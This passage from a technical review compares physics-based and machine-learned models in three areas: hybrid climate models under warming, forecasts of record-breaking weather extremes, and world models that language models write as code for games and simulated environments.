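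The hybrid's advantage is not clear-cut, because one purely neural model, DLESyM, also came close to the physics-based result. DLESyM's inputs may partly explain its success. Sea temperature has no value over land, so each team had to choose filler values. DLESyM's developers interpolated theirs from the sea and warmed them too, so the network also received warmer input over land. Several other teams used a constant and left it unchanged. But the choice of filler doesn't explain all the differences between models, because ACE2.1, one of the three models that cooled the land, did not use a constant.

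ACE2.1 also shows the limits of conservation laws. It is a variant of ACE2, which Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2*, designed to conserve the atmosphere's total dry air and moisture exactly. A model can conserve both totals and still put heat in the wrong place or get the timing wrong. *A Step Toward AI Modeling of the Whole Earth System* (Eos) reports that when researchers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide in ACE2-SOM, a related model with a simple ocean, the ocean surface warmed at a reasonable pace but the atmosphere jumped almost at once to its final state.

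NeuralGCM's dynamical core rules out more errors than enforcing a conserved total does, because it specifies how air and heat move from each cell to the next. *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature* (2025), which tested NeuralGCM against ACE2 and another neural model, also emphasises the core's role in constraining the response to warming. DLESyM shows that a network can sometimes get the surface pattern right without a core, but its developers chose to predict only a few variables, so the comparison reveals little about the winds and the stratosphere, where NeuralGCM did badly.

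### Inputs that stay in range

In a hybrid, the network is the part that depends on training data, so one remedy is to choose inputs for it that change less between climates. *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018) showed the need for this early on. A network trained on the present climate failed in a much warmer one. A network trained only on a climate with seas 4 degrees warmer worked at the equator of the present climate but failed at the poles, which were colder than anything in its data. Training on both climates let the network handle those in between.

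Humidity is an input that can be made more stable across climates. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so at 4 degrees of warming the amount of vapour can rise by roughly 30%, well past the values in the training data. Relative humidity, which is the amount of vapour divided by the maximum possible at that temperature, covers much the same range in the cooler and warmer climates. The only physics added is this division, which the engineer does before the data goes into the network.

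Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering and evaluation*, tested this in a full atmosphere model. They trained a network to imitate the model's own convection formula in the present climate, then replaced the formula with the network for five-year runs. With total water content as the input, the error in average rainfall rose from 0.651 millimetres a day in the present climate to 0.976 with seas 4 degrees warmer. Using relative humidity instead cut the warmer-climate error to 0.845, removing about two fifths of the increase. The error in outgoing heat radiation also fell, from 4.98 to 3.72 watts per square metre, but the simulation of reflected sunlight became less accurate, possibly because the model now produced too much cloud water.

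*CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) instead has a network learn suitable inputs. An encoder turns the temperature and water content at each height into a few new variables, and a second network, trained at the same time, predicts convection and other moist processes from them. Training penalises differences between the distributions of the new variables in the present climate and in a climate 4 degrees warmer, but it uses correct outputs only from the present climate. The table gives the average $R^2$ of the predictions for a simulated planet covered in ocean.

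| Inputs to the predictor | Present climate | 4 degrees warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and water content | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Variables learned by CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Most of the gain comes from replacing the raw inputs, and physicists had already achieved much of it by choosing relative humidity and buoyancy (how strongly a rising parcel of air would float) by hand. CERA's further gain requires giving its encoder temperatures and water content from the warmer climate in advance. This is reasonable for a planned study of warming, but not for a shift that nobody foresaw. Liu and O'Gorman also tested only single predictions and did not feed them back into a running climate model, where errors could build up.

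Performance drops a lot even with the best inputs. CERA's score falls from 0.75 to 0.53, and Germain and colleagues point out that their other inputs, such as temperature, still move outside the training range.

### Which part fails, and can anyone see it?

The experiment by Germain and colleagues answers the first question most clearly. Its network runs and reference runs used the same atmosphere model and differed only in the convection scheme, so the extra error in the warmer climate must start in the network. The explicit equations then spread that error to winds, clouds and rain elsewhere.

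For NeuralGCM, the evidence is less direct. Its worst errors involve processes that the network handles or inputs that it lacked, but the model's coarse grid (cells about 300 kilometres wide at the equator) could also contribute. Chen and colleagues suggest running the core with the network switched off to separate the network's effects from the grid's. The standard for judging these errors is also uncertain, because nobody has measured a world with seas 4 degrees warmer, and the physics-based models contain cloud formulas that scientists tuned to the past climate. But those models agree on which way the jets move, so NeuralGCM's error in the southern jet is probably real.

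A hybrid is easier to inspect than a purely neural model, but mainly where the network connects to the equations. Kochkov and colleagues could separate the moisture that winds carried into a column from the moisture that the network added or removed, and so calculate precipitation minus evaporation. They could not calculate precipitation and evaporation separately, because the network output only the net change. Chen and colleagues used the known equation for heat to trace the false cooling of the stratosphere to air that rises too strongly there, since air cools as it rises and expands. They suggest that the network causes this error because of a correlation with sea temperature in the training data, but this remains a hypothesis because the network's code contains no explicit rule that would confirm it.

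Relative humidity and buoyancy are also easier to inspect than CERA's variables because they have names and units. A program can flag a column of air outside the training range with either set of inputs, but a meteorologist would struggle to say what an unusual value of CERA's variables means. In the warmer climate, $R^2$ was 0.07 lower with relative humidity and buoyancy than with CERA's variables, but the results varied less between training runs.

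The explicit part also takes effort to inspect. Kochkov and colleagues count 376,578 lines of code in one conventional atmosphere model and 5,417 in GraphCast. The longer program is still more readable, because almost everything GraphCast has learned about the weather is in its weights.

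## Do physics-based weather models beat neural ones on record-breaking events?

Weather forecasting is the largest real-world comparison between equations written by people and networks trained on past weather. The usual explicit benchmark is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). HRES is a general circulation model with grid cells about 9 kilometres wide and 137 levels, more than 800 million cells in all, and ECMWF updates it once or twice a year. It is explicit because meteorologists can read and edit its rules, but it is far from simple. Its record is therefore little evidence about whether short rules extrapolate well, though it does help show whether equations derived from physics hold beyond the range of past weather.

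Neural networks usually forecast ordinary weather better than physics-based models do. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which GraphCast beat the physics-based HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures. GenCast, a network that produces a range of possible forecasts, beat ECMWF's physics-based equivalent on 97.2% of 1,320. But these scores average over the whole globe and every day of the test period, so rare events hardly affect them. A heat record is a harder test because the temperature is higher than any in the training data for that place and time of year.

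### The evidence for physics

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected the records that fell on land in 2020. For each grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which most of the networks train. Values beyond these limits in 2020 counted as records, which gave 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. (A single heatwave counts many times, once for each cell and time.)

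Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi mostly had smaller errors than HRES, as did Pangu-Weather for wind. On record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors than all three networks at nearly all lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks), with the widest gap in the first few days. The networks predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks, unlike physical equations, behave as if they had an "implicit cap" near the most extreme value in their training data.

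In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation more directly by retraining FourCastNet, an early neural weather model, without the strongest tropical cyclones. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so the team removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This took out roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. A control version lost the same amount of data but kept those storms. The team trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

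The control version forecast the storms about as well as one trained on all the data, although both made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms barely went below 980. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. It did about as well as the others on ordinary weather and storm tracks, so the usual scores did not reveal the failure.

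This is good evidence that FourCastNet couldn't extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones. All versions were tested on the same 20 storms, and the control rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. But the experiment covers only one network and one kind of event, and it doesn't include a physics-based model for comparison.

### Why a perfect forecast looks too mild on record days

The evidence from record-breaking events is open to a statistical objection. GraphCast and similar networks are deterministic, meaning they give one value for each place and time. As with TimesFM's flattened forecasts, training on squared error pushes that value towards the mean of the possible outcomes, even if the network has learned their probabilities perfectly.

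Suppose tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 38 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and the record is 40. The temperature will then exceed the record on 16% of such days. The table compares three forecasters who face this situation many times.

| Forecast | Average error, all days | Days above 40 | Days above 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean, 38 | 0 | 3.1 too low | 4.7 too low |
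| A random draw from the distribution | 0 | 3.1 too low | 4.7 too low |
| Always 40 | 2.0 too high | 1.1 too low | 2.7 too low |

The first forecast is the best single number by squared error, yet it looks 3.1 degrees too low on record days and would look 6.6 degrees too low on days above 44 degrees. So the error can grow steadily with the margin by which the record is broken even if the network's predictions aren't capped. The third forecaster exaggerates every day and looks best on record days. Scoring only the days when something extreme happened rewards people for predicting extremes too often, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

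Zhang and colleagues knew about the problem and ran other checks. In one, they selected cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors in these cases.

The second row of the table also limits the objection. On record days, a random draw falls short by as much on average as the mean does, and its typical error is larger (3.8 degrees against 3.2). HRES is a single run of a physical simulation, which is closer to a random draw than to a mean. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a run does well on record days because it doesn't shrink towards the mean. But the paper also found that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts in more than 80% of heat-record cases, while a random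 draw would be above it only about half the time. So HRES's advantage needs a further explanation, such as a tendency to exaggerate, better information or a reference dataset that favours it.

### Counting the false alarms

HRES's advantage on record heat comes partly from exaggeration. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three neural networks on the records of 2022, using the same starting data and reference for all four. The first author of the study that favoured physics-based models also co-wrote this paper. The table shows how many records each model missed and how many of its record forecasts were false alarms, over lead times from one to ten days.

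| Model | Heat records missed | Heat forecasts that were false | Wind records missed | Wind forecasts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

HRES predicted about 1.5 heat records for every one that occurred, while the networks predicted between 0.4 and 0.6. But HRES predicted nearly the right number of cold and wind records, so overprediction is less likely to explain its results there.

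The ranking depends on how a score treats misses and false alarms. When Biegert and colleagues measured squared error only where records had occurred, HRES generally came first, as in the earlier study. When they used a score that covers all cases but counts only errors beyond the record, HRES did considerably worse than all three networks at longer lead times. This score is also biased, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the record on opposite sides.

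A third measure estimates how much information each model's forecasts contain, after correcting them statistically. On this measure, the differences were much smaller. In an earlier test on 2020 data, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) found that GraphCast and FuXi contained more information about extremes than HRES in most settings. The correction used the same data as the test, so the results show the most information a forecaster could extract from each model.

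The right way to score a forecast depends on what protection costs the user and what they could lose without it. Messori and colleagues describe a study that compared HRES with AIFS, ECMWF's own neural model, on temperature and wind extremes. HRES missed fewer events, so it was more valuable where protection cost little compared with the possible loss, while AIFS was more valuable where protection was expensive.

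### Forecasts that give probabilities

Probabilistic forecasts don't require choosing a single number. A physics-based ensemble runs the simulation many times from slightly different starting states. Newer neural networks also produce ensembles. GenCast generates each forecast from different random noise. If 8 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the ensemble gives a 16% chance of breaking it, even if the average forecast is well below the record.

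The Brier score measures such a probability by its squared distance from what happened, which counts as 1 if the record fell and 0 if it didn't. A 16% forecast scores 0.71 if the record falls and 0.03 if it doesn't, and lower is better. To judge how far beyond the record the temperature goes, one can add up the Brier scores for every temperature above the record $u$:

$$\int_u^\infty \big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{x\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

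Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a temperature of at most $z$, $x$ is the temperature that occurred, and the second term is 1 if $x\le z$ and 0 otherwise. This is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, or "tail score" for short. Both scores include days without a record, so a model doesn't improve its score by exaggerating its forecasts.

Wessel and colleagues used these scores to evaluate forecasts of heat records over land in 2022. They compared two networks, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's ensemble of 50 physics-based forecasts. They also tested the physics ensemble with a statistical correction fitted to its 2018 and 2019 forecasts, since weather services rarely use the raw output. The Brier scores are for forecasts three days ahead, and the misses are for forecasts half a day to five days ahead.

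| Forecasts | Improvement in Brier score over raw physics | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | – | 39–45% |
| Physics, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

During the European heatwave of July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than every forecast in the physics ensemble, even those made twelve hours ahead. Both neural networks gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

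A simple correction removed most of the physics ensemble's complete misses. This suggests many of those misses happened because the ensemble was too narrow or slightly off, rather than because its equations break down in extreme heat. The correction didn't close the gap in the Brier score, partly because the corrected ensemble predicted too many records.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (*Beyond the record*, 2026) added cold and wind and looked at how far each record was broken. They tested four probabilistic neural networks on 2022 weather, using a coarser grid and records from 1979 to 2021. In forecasts two days ahead, the networks improved on the physics ensemble's tail score by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. At ten days, the gains shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold.

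The team then moved the threshold further beyond the record, in steps scaled to how much the yearly extremes vary at each place. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the networks' advantage for heat two days ahead grew to between 55% and 62%. This is weak evidence against a cap, because the physics ensemble predicted such extreme heat about eight times too often, and most of the networks' gain came from avoiding these false alarms. Such heat occurred in only 28 cases, counting each grid cell and time separately. In those cases, three of the four networks had worse tail scores than the physics ensemble.

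The results for cold are more convincing. There were 203 cases at the same depth, and all four networks had better tail scores than the physics ensemble on the cold that occurred. WeatherNext 2 scored 0.38 and the physics ensemble scored 0.74, where lower is better. But neighbouring grid cells often belong to the same cold spell, so there were fewer than 203 separate events.

For wind forecasts two days ahead, three networks scored 16% to 19% better than the physics ensemble at the record wind speed, but a small version of GenCast scored 29% worse. The three networks' advantage shrank for more extreme winds and longer lead times. At ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and another network, U-Cast, scored about 5% worse than the physics ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen scored better than the physics ensemble throughout.

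### Right place, weak winds

Results for tropical cyclones also differ between the general pattern of the weather and its peak strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested probabilistic networks on 178 cyclones. They turned each ensemble's predicted storm positions into a probability map and measured how much probability lay near the storm's actual position. For 41 storms in 2025, FGN (the network behind WeatherNext 2) beat the physics ensemble about 90% of the time, and the operational version of GenCast beat it 78% of the time. For 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the physics ensemble 68% of the time, and FourCastNet 3, also trained only on ERA5, beat it 58% of the time.

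On the 2025 storms, FGN and the operational GenCast still underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium lead times. The physics ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed within 10%. Accurate track forecasts are weak evidence that a model can extrapolate, because a cyclone mostly follows large-scale winds that are not rare. For example, the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms predicted tracks about as well as the version trained with them.

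In December 2022, a cold front in the United States lowered the temperature by more than 34 degrees in twelve hours. According to Messori and colleagues, neural networks predicted the front's timing and location better than physics-based models three to four days ahead, but blurred the sharp drop in temperature. High-resolution physics-based models produced a sharper front that moved too slowly. The researchers suspect that the networks had learned the typical speed of such fronts.

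Forecasters can combine neural and physics-based models. For floods in northern China in July 2023, one team used Pangu-Weather, a neural model, to supply the large-scale weather at the edges of a detailed regional physics model. This produced useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when a physics-based global model supplied the weather at the edges.

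### Two versions of the truth

The studies also disagree about which records were broken. Weather stations are too sparse to cover every grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with an estimate that combines observations and a physics-based model. The two common choices are ERA5, which uses an older version of ECMWF's model on a grid of about 31 kilometres, and the starting state of HRES, which uses a newer version on a 9-kilometre grid. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES starting states, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

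Van Velthoven and colleagues measured the errors of the deterministic forecasts for 2020 against each estimate. For each variable, both columns cover the same events, the records in ERA5, and the forecasts are two days ahead.

| Model | Heat error, ERA5 (degrees) | Heat error, HRES start (degrees) | Wind error, ERA5 (m/s) | Wind error, HRES start (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
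| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, changing the reference reverses the result. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored each model against its own reference, which here would mean comparing 0.87 for HRES with about 1.4 for the networks. The reversal also occurs in cases where both HRES and a network predicted a record, so the forecaster's dilemma can't explain it. For wind, HRES does better with either reference, so its advantage in predicting the strength of observed wind records is one of the firmer results in favour of physics.

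The scores of probabilistic networks also depend on the reference data. WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast received further training on HRES starting states. When Wessel and colleagues scored them against ERA5 instead, the two networks lost most of their advantage, and the physics ensemble had better Brier scores on records at midnight Greenwich time. Another version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, clearly beat the physics-based forecasts on the 2020 data when scored against ERA5 but did badly when scored against the HRES starting states.

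Station readings are a more neutral test, although both estimates use them. Wessel's team checked the forecasts against 5,778 stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. These gains are smaller than those in the main results, but they support the networks' advantage on heat.

### Is a local record out of distribution?

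A record in these studies is a record for one place and month. It might not be new to the network, for two reasons.

One is the training period. Wessel and colleagues define records relative to 1979 to 2017, but the copy of WeatherNext 2 that made the 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021. Some of the records it predicted may therefore have been less extreme than values in its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this by defining records relative to 1979 to 2021, though their networks' training data ended in different years, from 2018 to 2021. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the operational version of GraphCast was trained further on data from 2016 to 2021, which included the test year. It still did worse than HRES on the records, which suggests that its errors came at least partly from predicting averages, since its training data included those events.

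The other reason is that these networks train on the whole globe. A temperature of 40°C was a record for London in July 2022 but is common in many other places. So a local record is often a new combination of familiar conditions for the network rather than a value outside the range of its training data.

To test how much training on storms in one region helps in another, Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from FourCastNet's training data, then tested it on Category 5 storms in that region. It did much better than when strong cyclones were removed everywhere, and for 3 of the 13 Pacific storms it matched the version trained on all the data. Equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics had not helped, probably because those storms get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones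 get it from condensing water vapour.

The rain that flooded Dubai in 2024 was roughly twice the highest amount in the training data for the region, yet GraphCast and AIFS predicted it up to eight days ahead. Messori and colleagues report that researchers attribute this success to similar events in the training data from other regions.

The new results on heat and cold therefore show that probabilistic networks can predict many local records at least as well as a physics-based ensemble. How well they predict events when nothing similar has occurred anywhere in the training data remains untested by these results. Repeating the cyclone experiment with a probabilistic network would test this directly, but it would take a lot of computation. Training even one copy of FourCastNet, which needs much less, took about a week on four graphics processors.

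## Do world models written as programs beat learned ones in new situations?

Meteorologists spent decades writing the equations in models like HRES. For a board game or a small simulated shop, a language model can now write the whole transition rule as a program, sometimes in seconds. WorldCoder, an early example from 2024, plans by running its program without further calls to the language model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as efficient. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), WorldCoder needed little data and moved to new environments by editing its code. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) took a similar approach, using a tree search to decide which draft of the program to improve.

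### How a language model writes a world model

Most of these systems use the same loop. An agent acts in the environment, often at random, and records the transitions. A language model reads some of them, and sometimes a description of the rules, then writes a transition function. A checking program tests the function on the recorded transitions and sends any mismatches back to the language model for repair. Once no mismatches remain or the system reaches a preset limit, a planner uses the program to search for good actions.

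Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of numbered cells, with a locked door in cell 4. It records three transitions:

| Cell | Has key | Action | Next cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | right | 2 |
| 2 | no | right | 3 |
| 3 | no | right | 3 |

The language model's first draft is

```
def step(cell, has_key, door, action):
    if action == "right":
        cell = cell + 1
    return cell, has_key
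```

The draft gets the first two transitions right but wrongly puts the robot in cell 4 after the third. Any one of the exceptions below would fix this error. The table shows how well each works in two new situations, assuming the key really opens the door.

| The robot stays put if | Door moved to cell 6 | Robot has the key |
|---|---|---|
| it is in cell 3 | wrong | wrong |
| the next cell is the door | right | wrong |
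| the next cell is the door and it has no key | right | right |

All three repairs fit the data. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tries to prevent the first kind of mistake by prompting the language model to avoid conditions tied to one particular layout. The same prompt also calls for the shortest rule consistent with the data, which here would favour the second repair over the third. A planner using the second repair would find no way through the door, so the robot might never try the key and discover the error. A language model would probably choose the third repair anyway, using what it learned about keys in training rather than evidence from the three transitions.

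*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) accepts a repair only if it improves predictions on a separate set of recordings. This test would reject the first repair if those recordings included other layouts, but would reject the second only if they showed a robot reaching the door with a key.

Rare rules cause the same problem in larger programs. If a rule matters in one of every thousand random moves, a recording of 500 moves has a 61% chance of missing it. A program without the rule then passes every test, but a planner that looks for unusual winning moves may choose one where the rule matters. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) finds that high accuracy on random play does not guarantee that a program is good enough to play with. Checking that a program runs is a weaker test still. In *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), 93% of the world models generated with GPT-4.1-mini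 were valid, but their conditions for actions scored only 64 out of 100 for agreement with the reference versions.

### Twenty-four exact rollouts

Code has its largest advantage in the study of invented worlds by Schwoebel and colleagues. They wrote three small worlds by hand (a software project, an orchard and a hospital triage queue) and ran eight sequences of 20 actions in each. A rollout counted as exact only if every number in every state was right. The last column covers only the software project.

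| Predictor | What it received | Exact rollouts | Accuracy at tenfold quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by a language model | Rules in English | 24 of 24 | 100% |
| The same language model, predicting each state | Rules in English | 0 of 24 | 40% |
| Neural network | 10,000 transitions | – | 0% |

The first two rows are a fair comparison because the same language model had the same rules in both. Writing the rules once as code worked far better than applying them afresh at every step, because errors compound. With an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step, the share of $t$-step rollouts that stay exact is $(1-\epsilon)^t$. At a 2% error rate, 36% of 50-step rollouts are exact, and keeping 90% exact would require an error rate of about 0.2%. In the software project, the language model got about 60% of single transitions wrong, so an exact 20-step rollout there is practically impossible.

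Planning with the language model's predictions also worked worse than acting at random. In the software project, it scored 0.0, while random actions scored 3.8, although some of that failure may come from replies the planner could not read rather than from wrong predictions. An agent that planned with the code scored 7.5, the same as one that planned with the true rules.

The count of 24 overstates the evidence because the language model wrote only one program per world. The eight rollouts in each world tested the same program, so the result amounts to three correct programs out of three. The language model was also small, with 7 billion weights, and the best current models would make fewer errors per step.

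Errors from a wrong rule in a program also compound, but the rule produces the same error every time it applies, so fixing the rule once can remove that error from all future rollouts.

The third row is an unfair comparison because only the language model had the rules. When Schwoebel and colleagues withheld the rules and supplied only recorded transitions, the code scored 43%. Bigger language models did no better with the same kind of records. One with 30 billion weights scored 33%, and a reasoning model with 20 billion weights scored 43%. The team's explanation is that random actions rarely build up enough "debt" in the simulated project to reveal how debt causes bugs.

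In a further test, an agent started with a list of 108 possible rules and found the true one faster by picking the actions that would best tell them apart. This took 11.2 transitions on average, while random actions took 14.7 and never identified the rule in two of the five test cases. However, the true rule was always on the list, which an agent in an unfamiliar world can't count on.

The researchers also build OpenWorld, the software framework that the experiments promote, and they designed the worlds. They do report where the method breaks down. When they asked the 7-billion model to write worlds with more interacting rules, its accuracy fell quickly, even though it had all the rules in English:

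| Interacting rules | Accuracy of the program |
|---|---|
| 4 | 100% |
| 8 | 53% |
| 12 | 25% |
| 16 | 15% |

The three worlds in the main comparison were simple enough to avoid this drop. A stronger language model would probably handle more rules, but a single program that must get everything right at once will eventually become too hard to write.

### Many small programs

One remedy is to split the world model into small programs, each covering one regularity. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write hundreds of them for Atari video games. One might state that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing left on a platform moves the player two pixels left. Each program $i$ gives a probability $p_i$ for every possible next observation $o_{t+1}$, and the world model multiplies them together:

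$$p(o_{t+1}) \propto \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1})^{\theta_i}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the weight of program $i$, and the proportionality sign means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A program that makes no prediction about part of the observation assigns equal probability to all its possible values, so it leaves the product unchanged. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded observations as probable as possible, then deletes programs with very low weights.

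Suppose one program predicts that a zombie steps towards the player with probability 0.8, stays put with probability 0.1 and steps away with probability 0.1. A second predicts that it stays put with probability 0.8 and steps towards or away from the player with probability 0.1 each.

| Weight of second program | Towards | Stays | Away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
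| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

The first program has a weight of 1 throughout. If the recorded zombies nearly always chase the player, training pushes the second program's weight towards zero. Because the model outputs probabilities, it can describe a zombie that moves partly at random, which a single deterministic program can't.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the model on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on altered versions that rearranged familiar objects. The altered Pong had three balls and three opponents, and the altered Montezuma had a different map with more ladders and enemies. The program-based agents learned from a demonstration of the original game lasting under 1,000 frames, plus up to 3,000 steps of their own play. A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, and a Montezuma score is positive only if the agent reaches a key.

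| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma | Altered Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder (one program) | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World (many programs) | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World lost little on the altered levels and was the only agent to reach the key. The table is good evidence that many small programs beat one large one. It doesn't compare programs with neural world models, because PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, trains a network to choose actions without predicting their effects. With enough training, PPO played Pong far better than either program-based agent.

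*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) refines the idea for a survival game with many kinds of random events. Its system, OneLife, gives each small program a condition, such as "a zombie is near the player", and uses the program only when the condition is true. Training adjusts only the weights of programs that are relevant to what just happened. After learning from one playthrough with no goals or rewards, OneLife beat a strong baseline at ranking the true next state above false ones on 16 of 23 game mechanics. The game suits the method because the researchers rebuilt it so that the probabilities of the next state depend only on a complete list of objects and their properties.

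PoE-World combines small programs and predicts a spread of likely positions, and how much this imprecision matters depends on the test. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-Studio*, used a test that suits it badly. They held each chosen action in Montezuma for eight frames and counted a prediction as right only if the player ended on exactly the predicted pixel. PoE-World was right 0.3% of the time, and Mind-Studio, which writes one complete program, was right 48.7% of the time. Mind-Studio also had a file describing the scene, including the positions of walls. But in the earlier study, PoE-World had reached the key with its own planner.

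### Where rules win and where networks win

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, compared an agent that plans with a world model written as a program against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. A language model wrote each program from the game's rules and a few random games. The program-based agent matched or beat Gemini in 9 of 10 games, including 4 that the researchers had invented so that Gemini could not have seen them before. But the program-based agent also used a tree search to simulate many possible continuations before each move, and Gemini did not. Part of the advantage must come from this search, and a learned world model with the same search might have gained much of the same advantage.

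Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, made a more direct comparison. Small language models chose the next state from several candidates in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The researchers collected a model's errors on development questions and had GPT-5-mini write Python rules to correct them. They kept a rule only if it raised accuracy on those questions. In the combined system, the network assigns each candidate a probability $p_i$, the rules give it a score $E_i$, and the system picks the candidate with the highest

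$$p_i\,e^{\gamma E_i}$$

The researchers set $\gamma$ large enough that one full-strength rule can push the network's most likely candidate below its least likely one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training the networks on about half the available data.

| Environment and network size | Network alone | Rules alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, 1 billion weights | 61.7 | 54.7 | 68.3 |
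| ScienceWorld, 4 billion weights | 68.5 | 58.4 | 71.0 |
| WebShop, 1 billion weights | 45.9 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| WebShop, 4 billion weights | 46.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 |

A shop's pages follow fixed rules, and on questions about searches the programmed rules scored 100% and both networks 0%. ScienceWorld needs more common sense about materials and living things, which is harder to write as a few conditions. The combination came first in all four rows, but before training, adding the smaller network slightly lowered the rules' score on WebShop, from 83.4% to 80.9%. The test questions were new but came from the same environments as the training data, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions than about familiar ones.

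A world model can also predict more accurately yet lead to worse decisions. Bai and colleagues' PatchWorld writes programs for seven text environments. When an agent used these programs to look one step ahead, it succeeded 76.4% of the time on average, at least as often as agents that used a language model to predict outcomes. A second version, which stored exact wording from earlier observations, predicted the text more accurately but guided decisions less well. Much of the text in these environments is the same whatever the agent does, so a model can get most of the words right and still miss the difference between a good action and a bad one.

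### New layouts, new rules and new goals

Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, tested models on changes to the world itself. In their model, a neural network turns an image into named facts, such as which cell holds the agent, and logical rules written by people compute the next facts. They compared it with LeWorldModel, which uses neural networks for both steps.

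In one game, the agent slides across ice until it hits a rock, and the layout changes in every episode. With up to 20 moves allowed, the rule-based model solved every puzzle and LeWorldModel solved 69%. When only the shortest solution counted, the figures were 100% and 4%. In another game, the agent presses a button to open a door between two rooms. The researchers changed the door so that it opened and closed at every step, crushing anyone in the way, and replaced the door's rule in their model. The edited model solved 95% of the new puzzles and LeWorldModel solved 7%.

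LeWorldModel received no information about the change to the door, so the last result measures the value of being able to edit a rule, as with gravity on the Moon. The ice puzzles are a better test of prediction, though only the program started with the correct rules. LeWorldModel had some advantages too, including a new image every five moves, while the program planned everything from the first image.

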